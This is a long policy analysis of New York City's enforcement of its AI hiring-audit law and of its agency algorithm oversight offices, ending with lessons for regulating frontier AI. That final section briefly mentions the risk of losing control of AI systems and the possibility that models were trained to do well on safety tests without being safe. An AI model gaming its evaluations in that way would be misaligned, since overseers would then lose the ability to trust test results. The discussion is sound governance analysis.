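Rotation forces a company to change auditors every few years, so that the two do not become too close. There is little evidence that this works. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reports, probably because plants also chose the replacement. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation when Congress was debating the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but Congress did not adopt it. In New York, a strict rule could leave an employer without an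 eligible auditor, since some of the 11 firms may already have advised the employer or its vendor. Rotation makes more sense if the oversight body picks the next auditor.

Public inspection means that someone checks the auditors' work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a nonprofit board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. *Auditing Work* suggests a similar body for algorithm audits. Of the three remedies, inspection has the most support in the evidence from Gujarat, although the repeat readings there were part of a larger package of changes.

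Inspectors need to check only a sample of reports. If each report has an independent 20% chance of being checked, the probability that an auditor that falsifies *k* reports has at least one of them checked is 1 − 0.8*ᵏ*. That is 20% for one false report, 67% for five and 89% for ten. An auditor can still cheat occasionally at fairly low risk, but it can't safely build a business on leniency if the check detects the problem and the auditor then loses its licence.

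Inspectors can also choose reports that look suspicious. In Gujarat, the readings clustered just below the legal limit. In bias audits, the equivalent would be many impact ratios slightly above 0.8 and very few slightly below, particularly if they came from one auditor. A low fee is another clue. If it doesn't cover the labour of obtaining and checking the data, the auditor probably skipped some of that work.

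A city that can't yet afford a central fund could start by repeating 30 audits chosen at random, using records its staff obtain directly from vendors. If nearly all the ratios match the originals, the city can spend its money on finding employers that never commissioned an audit. If many don't, it will have the kind of evidence that persuaded Gujarat's regulator to change the system.

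## Finding violations and enforcing the law

An honest audit helps applicants only if the employers that need one obtain it. Under Local Law 144, DCWP has to find the employers that don't. For the first two years, it investigated mainly when someone reported a violation, and it received two complaints. There could have been that few whether nearly all employers were obeying the law or nearly all were ignoring it.

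### What 155 students could see from outside

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tried to measure compliance without waiting for complaints. In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students act as keen job seekers. The students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for an audit report and for the notice that tells applicants about the software. Among 391 employers, the study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had both in a form that seemed to meet the law.

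Even trained searchers had trouble finding the documents. Students often ran out of time after clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit. The researchers found two of the reports only after writing to the employers.

Most of the employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, largely for professional jobs. The researchers drew the sample from a list that included employers already known to have posted audits, which probably raised the count. But the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send privately to applicants.

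The compliance rate can't be calculated from 18 reports from 391 employers, about 5%, because the law applies only to employers that use a covered tool, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, or might have concluded that DCWP's narrow definition excludes its software. It might also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell whether a missing disclosure is a violation or means that the law does not apply, a situation Wright and colleagues call null compliance.

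If a share *u* of the 391 employers used covered tools, and all 18 that posted audits were among them, the compliance rate was 18 ÷ (391 × *u*).

| Share of employers using covered tools | Employers that needed an audit | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 20 | 92% |
| 10% | about 39 | 46% |
| 25% | about 98 | 18% |
| 50% | about 196 | 9% |

A survey of how many employers use AI in hiring would not show which row of the table is right, because the law does not cover all such software. The true rate could also be lower than the table shows, since some employers may post audits that the law doesn't require. One employer argued in a long disclaimer above its audit that the law did not cover its tool.

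Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used covered tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. That choice fully complies with the law, but outsiders cannot distinguish it from ignoring the law.

Some patterns are more suspicious than posting nothing. An employer that posts a notice has admitted using a covered tool, so its website should also have an audit. The counts suggest that about two employers in the sample posted a notice but no audit. Several auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work*, the companion study, also said that some of their clients had paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to publish it. Those clients broke the law if they kept using the system.

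Much of this uncertainty would be avoided if Local Law 144 required every employer above a certain size to post either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. New York City's salary disclosure rule works in a similar way. Most job advertisements must state a salary range, so a reader who sees no range has probably found a violation, without needing to know anything about the company's internal practices.

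### What the state's auditors found inside the agency

In a December 2025 report on DCWP's first two years of enforcement, the state comptroller's auditors judged the system "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper.

The auditors phoned 311, the city's helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring software. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the auditors made 12 calls and that eight went to the State Department of Labor. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

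Few people complained, probably because most applicants did not know that software had assessed them. Misdirected calls can't explain the lack of complaints by themselves. If real callers were misdirected as often as the auditors were, the two complaints that got through would imply only about eight attempts in two years, in a city with thousands of employers.

People do complain to DCWP about violations they can see. The agency also enforces the city's Fair Workweek Law, which restricts unpredictable scheduling, and a fast food worker whose shift changes at short notice finds out immediately. DCWP received 206 complaints under that law in 2024, according to citymeetings.nyc's hearing transcript *Fair Workweek complaint statistics for recent years* (2025).

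DCWP also reviewed 32 companies without waiting for complaints and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. According to DCI Consulting, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and the public posting. One company may account for several of the 17, and the auditors did not prove any of them, so the count doesn't show that half the companies broke the law. But DCWP's reviewers had probably missed a good deal that was visible on public web pages. They had not used their own agency's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

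The way DCWP chose the companies was a bigger flaw. It took them from lists of published audits that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so employers risked an inspection only if they had published an audit.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint instructions, better tracking, cross-training for staff, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and more use of interviews and software demonstrations. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It said it might review some of the possible violations the auditors had identified, but would not commit to investigating them all.

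The commissioner at the time had already told the City Council that DCWP lacked expertise in AI and discrimination, that the de Blasio administration had given it no new resources to fill that gap, and that DCWP had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She promised to continue an "education-first approach".

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fairly cite a lack of money for its limited enforcement, and the Council shares the blame for that shortage. The lack of complaints is a poor excuse, because few applicants can see a violation. The department's efforts to educate people about the law were also limited. In August 2026, its page about the law still featured three roundtables, all from May 2023, before enforcement began.

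Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to look for violations on its own initiative, but the comptroller's auditors concluded that proactive enforcement is allowed. The law's text neither mentions inspections nor forbids them. Officials can read public websites, as DCWP did with the 32 companies. Private records are harder to obtain, so drafters should include in the law a power to demand them.

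### What an employer stands to lose

Suppose an employer uses a covered tool on 250 working days a year, and a bias audit would cost it $20,000. (This price is an assumption.) New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) treats every day of unlawful use as a separate violation. Within the law's limits, DCWP set fines of $375 for the first violation, $1,350 for the second and $1,500 for each one after that, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Penalty Schedule* (2022) reports. A full year of violations would therefore cost:

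$375 + $1,350 + (248 × $1,500) = $373,725

An employer that cares only about money will buy the $20,000 audit if the chance that DCWP catches it and fines it $373,725 in a given year is more than about 5%, because the expected fine then exceeds the price of the audit. An agency that caught one offender in 15 each year would give such employers enough reason to comply.

For an employer that posted nothing, the real chance of detection was probably close to zero. If it was one in 1,000, the expected fine was about $374 a year. Tripling every fine would have raised that to about $1,100, still far below the cost of an audit. Increasing the chance of detection to one in ten, with the same fines, would have raised the expected fine to about $37,000.

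Inspecting more employers would not have been enough if the inspections were as poor as DCWP's review of the 32 companies. If reviewers noticed only one violation in 17, inspecting every employer every year would have given an offender only a 6% chance of being caught, barely above the break-even point.

The fines are large only if DCWP charges for every day. It might settle for less, or charge only for the days it can prove.

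| Days charged | Total fine | Chance of detection above which the audit pays |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | $373,725 | 5% |
| 50 | $73,725 | 27% |
| 10 | $13,725 | None: even certain detection costs less than the audit |

Failing to notify applicants is a separate violation and could push the total much higher. Wright and colleagues point out that the law leaves it unclear whether to count violations by system, applicant or job posting. If each applicant who wasn't notified counts as a violation, 1,000 of them could add about $1.5 million.

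Complying can also cost more than the auditor's fee, because a published impact ratio below 0.8 might attract a discrimination lawsuit. Wright and colleagues suspect some lawyers advise employers that breaking Local Law 144 is less risky than complying. If publication added a 10% chance of losing $500,000 in court, complying would cost $70,000 on average and the break-even chance of detection would rise to 19%. One remedy is a safe harbour that would protect employers from some liability for what they disclose. But a city can't grant immunity from federal law, and a generous safe harbour might protect employers that knowingly keep using a biased tool.

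Many employers don't make this calculation, or they worry about their reputations as well as fines. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had begun to avoid hiring tools altogether, despite the absence of enforcement. The law may therefore have changed how cautious employers behave while giving the rest little reason to obey it.

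### How the same agency recovered $131.5 million

In September 2026 DCWP reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash. NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026) puts the workers' share at more than $115 million, or about $440 each for more than 260,000 people. The rest goes to civil penalties and costs. The source is a press release, and no court tested the city's figures because the company settled, but the size of the recovery is not in doubt.

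The case began with complaints from dozens of workers who said DoorDash had paid them late or not at all. Workers Justice Project, an advocacy group, helped many of them file. DCWP then used detailed pay data to find other workers who had received less than the city's minimum pay rate.

A few dozen complaints could lead to payments for 260,000 people because DCWP had data on workers who had never complained. A company that pays for deliveries has to track the work and the payments to run its business, and investigators can compare those payments with the minimum rate. Local Law 144 provides no similar records or benchmark. Employers do not have to file their audits with DCWP or record how recruiters used a score, so even a well-founded complaint about one employer's software would not have given DCWP records in which to look for other violations.

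New leadership, as well as records, may explain part of the difference. Mayor Mamdani's commissioner, Samuel Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, which may explain why the DoorDash settlement was so large. But his arrival can't explain why DCWP enforced one law so much harder than another at the same time. Under earlier leadership, the agency won $20 million from the restaurant chain Chipotle in 2022 and more than $10 million from other fast food and retail cases in 2023 and 2024, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Fair Workweek Law and its enforcement* (2025). Those last two years overlap with the period in which it did so little about hiring software.

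More staff and better skills also helped. DCWP now has a Research and Analytics Division, which contributed to the DoorDash recovery, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. The division could help with hiring software too, but it would first need data.

DCWP also has far fewer delivery companies than employers to watch, and that would remain an advantage even if Local Law 144 required better records. It is probably not decisive, though, because the scheduling law covers many restaurants and shops and has still led to more than 400 investigations since 2017.

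The best rival explanation is that workers can see and measure what they have lost. Someone who delivered meals without being paid knows it and has good reason to complain. Under the settlement, a worker whom DoorDash failed to pay $1,000 will receive $3,000. An applicant who reports a missing bias audit gets nothing, because any fine goes to the city, and nobody can say whether she would have got the job if the audit had been done. Better records would help DCWP find violations, but they would not give applicants a reason to report them. A payment to each applicant who should have received a notice might give them that reason.

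The settlement also reduces DCWP's dependence on complaints. The agency is working with Workers Justice Project and a research group, the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, on software that lets workers send the agency their trip and earnings data. Job applicants have no comparable data to send because the employer and the vendor hold the scores.

### Enforcement by late 2026

It is unclear whether the city has ever fined anyone under Local Law 144. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, dates the first penalties to late 2025, but there seems to be no public record of a named employer paying one. The comptroller's auditors found that enforcement actions were rare up to June 2025 and that there was no follow-up to check whether employers had fixed the problem. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, an August 2026 legal briefing from the Washington Legal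 Foundation, still refers to "quiet enforcement activity" and mentions no penalty.

The Mamdani administration publicises its victories. In July 2026 it announced settlements totalling more than $2.3 million with four companies over scheduling and paid leave, as Law360's *NYC Hits Walgreens, 3 Others With $2.3M In Worker Pay Fines* reported. It would probably have announced a large fine over hiring software too. It may have reached a small or confidential settlement, but that would do little to deter other employers.

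The agency now has more money and staff, and Levine has made algorithmic decision-making one of his early priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Hiring audits still compete for attention with subscription traps, hidden fees and personalised prices, which affect more people and are easier to explain to voters.

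DCWP's refusal to look for violations proactively predates Levine, and he could reverse at least part of it without new legislation. His term will provide some evidence about what held enforcement back. If DCWP has the staff and a willing commissioner but still no hiring cases by the end of 2027, the obstacle is probably the law's narrow definition or its lack of records. If it brings several cases under the current law, leadership and money mattered more than the DoorDash comparison suggests.

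### A first year of inspections

DCWP could start with the audit firms, which would take little work because Gerchick and colleagues found only 11 of them. It could ask each firm which employers' tools it had audited under the law, then check whether those employers had posted a summary. Some employers without a posted summary would have stopped using the tool or commissioned the audit out of caution. The rest would have to explain why they had paid for an audit and not posted the summary. Auditors may have promised their clients secrecy, so DCWP might need a subpoena. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, though it discusses this power mainly in connection with consumer protection law.

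DCWP also needs to survey a random sample of employers, including those that have posted nothing. Suppose it lists 3,000 larger employers with jobs in the city and draws 300. Each would answer one page of plain questions about whether any software scores, ranks, tags or filters its applicants, which product it uses, and what the recruiter sees. An employer that believes the law does not apply would say which of the rule's three tests it considered and why it answered no. A named manager would sign the form.

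If 90 of the 300 said they used such software, the share among all 3,000 would probably be between 25% and 35%. DCWP could then use the managers' reasons to help estimate how many of those employers need an audit, the number that Wright and colleagues lacked.

Some employers will falsely answer no, so inspectors have to check some of the negative answers by watching a demonstration of the software and asking for a log of which applications recruiters opened. Checking at random would not deter many employers from lying. If inspectors received 210 negative answers and had time to check 30, an employer that lied would face a 10% chance of being selected and then a one-in-seven chance of being checked. The overall chance would be 1.4%, well below the 5% needed to make complying worthwhile.

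Inspectors can improve those odds by choosing whom to check. Vendors advertise their customers, and the web address of an online application form often contains the vendor's name. If these clues narrowed the doubtful answers to 50, checking 30 of them would raise a liar's overall risk to 6%. A separate penalty for false answers would further discourage lying.

Two people should review each posted audit separately, using the same form and with help from the city's technology office. DCWP can then estimate how many faults both reviewers missed, using the same method as for estimating what a register leaves out. If one reviewer finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and eight are the same, the total is probably about 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. Together they found 14, so they probably missed one. If only three were the same, the estimated total would be 40, and DCWP should retrain its reviewers before relying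 on their findings.

An employer with a missing or defective audit could have 30 days to fix it. If it missed that deadline, DCWP would fine it for each day since the department's first letter and publish the employer's name, the violation and the fine. An employer that came forward before DCWP selected it would pay nothing for earlier days. This would remove the current advantage of staying silent, although some employers would wait to see whether DCWP was serious about enforcement.

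Complaints would still be useful, especially from recruiters who know how their employers use a score. DCWP could make a dozen test calls to 311 every three months and publish how many were routed correctly.

The work looks manageable. It would take 2,550 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's time, if each of the 300 forms took two hours to process, each of the 90 software users took 15 hours to review and each of the 30 checks took 20 hours. The hours per task are guesses, but a trial with 30 employers would provide measured figures.

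DCWP should publish the violation rate in the random sample separately from the number of cases that began with a tip or a suspicious record. A rise in those cases might mean only that the agency was looking harder, but if the rate in the random sample fell from one year to the next, more employers were probably obeying the law.

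## Keeping the oversight office staffed and the law under repair

An office can compare violation rates from year to year only if it stays open and keeps its inspectors. Since 2019, New York City has assigned oversight of its agencies' algorithms to a single officer, then to a technology department, and then to a new office that did not open on schedule.

### An officer with ten duties

Mayor de Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer in November 2019, the month the task force reported. *Executive Order No. 50* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2019) gave the officer ten duties, including writing policies for the fair use of algorithms, designing a way to rank tools by risk, and setting up a procedure to investigate complaints from people a tool had harmed. The officer reported to the director of the Mayor's Office of Operations. Agencies had to "fully cooperate",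 but the order gave the officer no power to stop a tool or penalise anyone.

The order lasted 25 months. City & State's *State comptroller* (2023), an account of an audit by Comptroller Tom DiNapoli's office, reports that the city used that time to create a framework for agencies to report their tools, but produced no policies on responsible use and no way to handle complaints. The Covid-19 pandemic began four months after the order, which may excuse some of this. The officer also had to send the mayor and Council a progress report only every two years, starting in December 2020, so one report was due before the post ended.

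Mayor Adams abolished the post in 2022, when he merged the city's technology offices into the Office of Technology and Innovation. In the same year the Council passed Local Law 35, which kept the duty to report tools. This allows a rough comparison between an executive order and a statute. The city has produced a list of tools for every year since the reporting duty became law, but in April 2026 it still had no complaints procedure, which only the order had required.

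The comparison is imperfect because collecting forms is easier than investigating complaints and the reporting framework already existed. But a new mayor can drop a predecessor's order alone, while repealing a local law takes a Council vote.

### What the state's auditors found

The 2023 audit covered four agencies from January 2019 to November 2022. None had a formal policy for tracking what its tools were for or what they achieved, and only the child welfare agency kept detailed records. The police said a federal standards institute had evaluated their facial recognition tool, but the auditors found no evidence that the police had reviewed that evaluation or decided how accurate the tool had to be. The Department of Buildings said it used no AI itself, but it let private inspectors use AI to check building facades and did not know which tools they used.

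Agencies reported 23 tools to the city for 2020, but the public list contained only 16. The Department of Probation reported some that year, but the city decided they did not need to be disclosed. Probation also listed nothing for 2025. It may have retired its tools, but the public lists never showed that it had any.

City Hall replied that much of the audit concerned the previous administration, and that the new technology office put the city in a strong position to do better. DiNapoli's office published a follow-up report on 27 August 2026. According to Smart Cities Dive, the technology office had "partially implemented" all three recommendations, which were to adopt a unified framework, identify gaps in policy, and put effective policies in place.

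| Task | De Blasio's order, 2019 | State audit, 2023 | Follow-up, as of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the tools in use | Required | Incomplete | Still incomplete |
| Set rules for responsible use | Required | None | Preliminary guidance on generative AI, no consistent citywide standards |
| Assess each tool's risks | Required | Left to each agency | In development, voluntary |
| Handle public complaints | Required | No procedure | No formal procedure |

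The auditors also credited the city with convening an AI steering committee. De Blasio's order had already provided for one that would meet quarterly, so part of the city's progress since 2023 was replacing something it had given up.

McDonough reported that the technology office responded by pointing to the record number of tools on its latest list. That is a fair point, but listing tools was the one task that a statute already required. New York City's mayors only partly explain the shortcomings in the other tasks. In 2025 DiNapoli's office found that the state government had no effective AI framework for its own agencies.

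### Thirty-seven goals, 35 "addressed"

The Adams administration published the City of New York's *NYC AI Action Plan* later in 2023. In a foreword, the mayor called it "a vital roadmap for productive and responsible use". But Julia Stoyanovich, the computer scientist who had served on the task force, said in NYU Tandon's *The US has failed to pass AI regulation* that it pained her that "we're not very far along five or six years after we started".

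The plan had 37 goals with target dates, and by November 2025 the technology office said it had "addressed" 35 of them. That word could cover unfinished work. One goal, Initiative 1.6, called for a process to assess the risks of AI projects. In October 2024 Alex Foard of the technology office told the Council that concerns about bias and discrimination were "being addressed" through this initiative, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 199 Office of Algorithmic Data Integrity* (2024). Eighteen months later, the state's auditors found that the process was still in development.

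The office did not say which two goals it had left out, so initiative 1.6 may have been one of them. If it was among the 35, "addressed" included work the office had begun but not finished. A goal such as "assess the ten riskiest tools by June 2024" would have left less room for interpretation.

### The GUARD Act's three laws

The Council passed the GUARD Act in November 2025 as three bills, which intro.nyc lists as Local Laws 188, 193 and 195 of 2025.

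- Local Law 188 creates the Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The office assesses a tool's risks before an agency uses it, runs a public website for comments, receives complaints, takes corrective action, and reports its results to the Council and the mayor.
- Local Law 193 requires the office to set basic standards for agencies that develop, buy or use AI affecting the public. The New York City Council says these will cover fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation.
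- Local Law 195 requires the office to publish a list of every AI system it has assessed before deployment.

Adams's spokesperson did not say whether the mayor would sign the bills, but a New York City bill becomes law without the mayor's signature if he does not veto it within 30 days. As first introduced, the bill creating the office was to take effect 180 days after becoming law. Counted from late December, that period ends in late June, which fits the June 2026 deadline for creating the office. The laws on standards and on the list can produce nothing until the office exists.

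The Council strengthened the office between the first draft and the final vote. Under New York City Council's *Int. No. 199*, the version from early 2024, the office could analyse tools, advise agencies and investigate complaints, but it could not require changes. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project asked for "real enforcement authority" that October, as citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Darío Maestro* (2024) records, and the final bill added corrective action. Corrective action could mean an order to switch a tool off or a letter suggesting improvements, and the office's first dispute with a large agency will probably settle which.

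Maestro also wanted the legislation to spell out standards for tools and audits. The New York Civil Liberties Union opposed the three bills in their 2024 form for a similar reason, warning in *Testimony by Daniel Schwarz* (citymeetings.nyc, 2024) that they could entrench ineffective rules. The Council left the standards for the office to write. This is sensible if the office has experts who can update them as the technology changes, but an office with no staff can't write them at all.

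### Six posts and no announced director

When the bills passed, Council Member Gutiérrez, the office's main sponsor, warned, "Without real staff, oversight becomes a slogan." Her aides were drafting a memo to keep the work from stalling when Mamdani took over. By September 2026, City Hall had budgeted for six posts and said the office was moving ahead, but it had not announced a director or anything more about the office's work.

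The new administration does have people who know the subject. City & State's *City Hall hires expert on AI and privacy* (2026) reported in March that Rashida Richardson, who edited the 2019 shadow report on the task force, had become a senior adviser under Julia Kerson, the deputy mayor for operations. Her job description does not specifically mention AI policy, but a City Hall source expected her to work on it.

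Six people could do a useful amount of work if they chose their cases carefully. Suppose, as a rough guess, that four of them each spend 1,500 hours a year assessing tools and that a full assessment takes 300 hours. They could complete 20 assessments a year. That would probably keep up with new tools, since at least ten entries on the 2025 list were new that year, but assessing all 86 would take more than four years. If they first spent ten hours screening each of the 86, they would still have time for 17 full assessments that year.

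### Inside the technology department or outside it

New York's 2019 oversight officer worked outside the technology department, and the duties moved inside it in 2022. Neither arrangement produced citywide standards or a complaints procedure, so moving the office again is unlikely to be enough.

There is still a good reason to keep it out of the technology department, which builds and runs tools itself. The department has eight entries of its own in City of New York's *LL35* (2026), the list of tools for 2025. It also built MyCity, an online portal with an AI chatbot, at a cost of about $100 million. New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* concluded that the project was "poorly managed" and that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent answers. (The city comptroller is a separate official from the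 state's.)

Journalists had already caught New York City's AI chatbot telling businesses to break the law, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In January 2026, Mayor Mamdani called it "unusable" and said ending it would help close a budget gap. An assessor inside the technology department would have had to tell their boss that a prominent project did not work, while reporters and an elected auditor could say so with much less risk to their jobs.

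The Council describes the new office as independent, but under the 2024 draft the technology commissioner would have established it and the mayor would have appointed its director. Such a director could criticise the Department of Buildings quite freely but would need more courage to criticise the commissioner or the mayor. A fixed term, with removal only for misconduct, would probably protect the director more than separate premises would.

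Foard argued against a separate office. He told the Council that it might "unintentionally dismantle" work in progress, including the staffing behind the yearly list, and that it would take over some of the Commission on Human Rights' powers to investigate and enforce. His worry about lost work is reasonable, since the complaints procedure de Blasio had ordered did not survive the 2022 reorganisation. But the risk assessment process he wanted to protect was still unfinished in 2026, so the city would have lost less by moving it than he suggested.

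John Paul Farmer, chief technology officer under de Blasio, told City & State that he would watch whether City Hall empowered the office, whether it had a place in "key decision making and approval processes", and whether its reviews were quick enough for agencies. He also wanted agencies to be able to test low-risk tools easily. An independent office without a place in those processes might hear about a tool only after an agency had signed the contract. If reviews took a year, agencies would have a strong reason to describe their software as exempt.

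Independence and Farmer's conditions are compatible. The city could bar agencies from signing a contract for a covered tool until the office had replied, and give the office a deadline of, say, 10 working days for a screening and 60 for a full assessment. If the office missed the deadline, a low-risk tool could go ahead, but a tool that affects someone's liberty, children or income would have to wait. The agency would then have a reason to complain about the office's understaffing, which might help the office get a larger budget.

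The head of technology also has less direct access to the mayor under Mamdani. That official reported to the mayor under Adams but now reports to Kerson. An office inside the department would be at least two steps from the mayor, who can settle its disputes with the police. The 2019 officer, who reported to the director of Operations, was not much closer.

### Signs that an office is fading

The city can budget for a post without filling it, so the number of people on the payroll and the director's start date are better evidence of staffing than a budget line. The 2024 draft gave the mayor 90 days to replace a director who left, which is a reasonable limit for the first appointment too. A 90-day period starting at the end of June 2026 ended in late September. Empty posts are also easy to cut in the next budget, because nobody has to be dismissed.

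Late reports are another warning sign. The technology office published a progress report on the AI Action Plan in October 2024, and thirteen months later it was still promising the next one "in the coming weeks". Local Law 35 sets 31 March as the deadline for the yearly list of tools. The Council intends the new office to take over responsibility for that law, so the March 2027 list will be an early test of the transfer. A late list, or one that drops agencies or questions included in the previous edition, would be a sign of trouble.

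Goals can also change meaning without anyone announcing it. To catch this, a reader can save each goal's original wording and target date, then ask for the document, rule or decision that completed it. If a goal is described as "addressed", "launched" or "under way", there probably isn't one yet. A reader can also check whether a new promise repeats an old one. De Blasio ordered a complaints procedure in 2019, and the Council required one again in 2025.

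### Which repairs have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for outside audits. The Department of Investigation's yearly reviews of police surveillance gave the Council the material for its 2025 amendments, and DiNapoli's follow-up showed that basic tasks remained undone under goals described as "addressed". It is less clear that the 2023 audit caused the progress that followed, since the Adams administration was already recruiting someone to write an AI strategy the month before the audit appeared. Auditors can recommend changes but cannot require them, so their work has the most effect when a legislature is ready to use it.

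The evidence for review dates is weaker. The yearly police reviews worked, but they combined a fixed date with an outside reviewer who had staff and a legal duty to do the review. When the technology office had to report on its own plan, the date slipped. A drafter should name someone outside the office to do the review and require the Council to hold a hearing on the results within, say, 90 days. The first review should come after one year, because the 2019 post lasted only a little over two years.

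There is good evidence that oversight offices lack resources, but little evidence on whether protected budgets would help. The same technology office runs New York's open data programme, which is based on a statute. Reinvent Albany's *Testimony to the NYC Council for Preliminary Budget Hearing* (2026) said a lack of staff, especially developers, continued to undermine the programme, and asked the Council to fund 11 full-time posts. The advocacy groups were lobbying for this money, but their account matches what happened with the hiring law, which also gave an agency new duties without new resources.

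New York State is trying a different way to pay for oversight. Its new office for advanced AI is funded by fees on developers, according to New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. This should make the office's budget harder to cut in a bad year. But the office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Reserved funding alone does not ensure quick hiring, and whether the fees protect staff positions will become clear only after at least one budget crisis.

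## How far the cities' experience applies to frontier AI

New York State's new office will oversee developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These companies have little in common with a Manhattan firm that buys a résumé ranker. Still, it is tempting to conclude from the city's record that laws on frontier AI will disappoint as well. The argument runs like this:

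1. New York City's laws lost force wherever the regulated party controlled the next step, for example by deciding whether the law applied, holding the information or choosing the auditor.
2. Laws on frontier AI have to get through the same steps.
3. AI developers have as much reason as employers and city agencies to use that control in their own favour.
4. Nothing about frontier AI makes up for this.
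5. So laws on frontier AI will also achieve much less than their sponsors promise.

Good evidence supports the claim about New York, though most of it comes from one city with small fines and little funding. The steps also seem much the same for frontier AI. Someone has to decide which developers a law covers, find out what they are doing, judge the tests and catch violations. A register matters less, because anyone who follows the industry can name the leading developers.

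The claim about incentives is harder to assess. A developer that reveals how it trains its models may lose its lead over competitors, which is a stronger reason for secrecy than most employers have. But some developers have asked for oversight. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving outsiders employee-like access. By contrast, employers who commented on New York's hiring rule mostly asked the city to narrow it.

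Frontier developers are in some ways much easier to oversee than employers, so the weakest claim is that nothing offsets these problems.

### Fewer companies, stronger powers and a bigger audience

A regulator that covers ten developers can visit all of them, whereas the city's consumer agency has to watch thousands of employers without knowing how many use covered software. Having so few companies also mostly removes the problem of null compliance, where outsiders can't tell whether a missing disclosure is a violation. If a law requires every large developer to publish a safety plan and one has no plan on its website, an outsider can be fairly sure that the developer is violating the law.

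National governments and the European Union can also impose penalties that would matter to a large company. But a national government can use its powers against oversight too. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) describes how the Trump administration set up a Justice Department unit to challenge state AI laws in court. It sued Colorado first, and within about five weeks the state had stripped its law of most of its force.

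Frontier AI gets far more public attention than hiring software ever did. On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned AI companies in a committee of all 51 members, a format it had not used since 2022. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports that the city called it the first such hearing in the nation and the world. The Council had invited the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, though Fortune's sources expected none of them to come. Representatives of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta answered questions under oath after a panel of whistleblowers spoke. Speaker Julie Menin asked how likely a catastrophe was and whether the companies had insurance for one. EPIC reports that no representative could give a probability or confirm that such insurance existed.

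Under the bills before the Council, as Gioino describes them, a company could sell an AI system in the city only if outsiders had validated it and it had a kill switch. Whistleblowers would receive money for reporting violations, and residents harmed by an AI tool after someone bypassed its safeguards could sue the company. Menin once ran the department that now enforces Local Law 144. The bills address one of that law's worst weaknesses by giving people a reason to report violations, but the validation requirement could easily repeat another. If sellers choose their own validators and no rule fixes what the validators must measure, the city will probably get documents as uneven as the bias audits under Local Law 144.

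### Speed, scarce experts and harm without a complainant

Frontier models change faster than an audit cycle. On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The risk report was from August, and the review concerned the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days before the review was published. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, Anthropic made as much progress in 113 days as it would previously have made in more than seven months. A bias audit that is almost a year old can still describe roughly the same résumé ranker, but a risk assessment of that age would describe a model that the company had long since replaced.

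Experts are also scarce. Anthropic brought in six METR staff. If ten developers each brought in that many evaluators, they would need 60 people who understand frontier training and are willing to work for an outside body. METR is already one of the four organisations assessing OpenAI. New York's market for bias audits was also small, but a competent statistician can learn to calculate an impact ratio in an afternoon.

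Nobody has an equivalent formula for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" such risks is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring them. Training may simply have taught the models to do well on the tests. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said at a conference in October that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare, and that they may test a model without the surrounding software that lets it act (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

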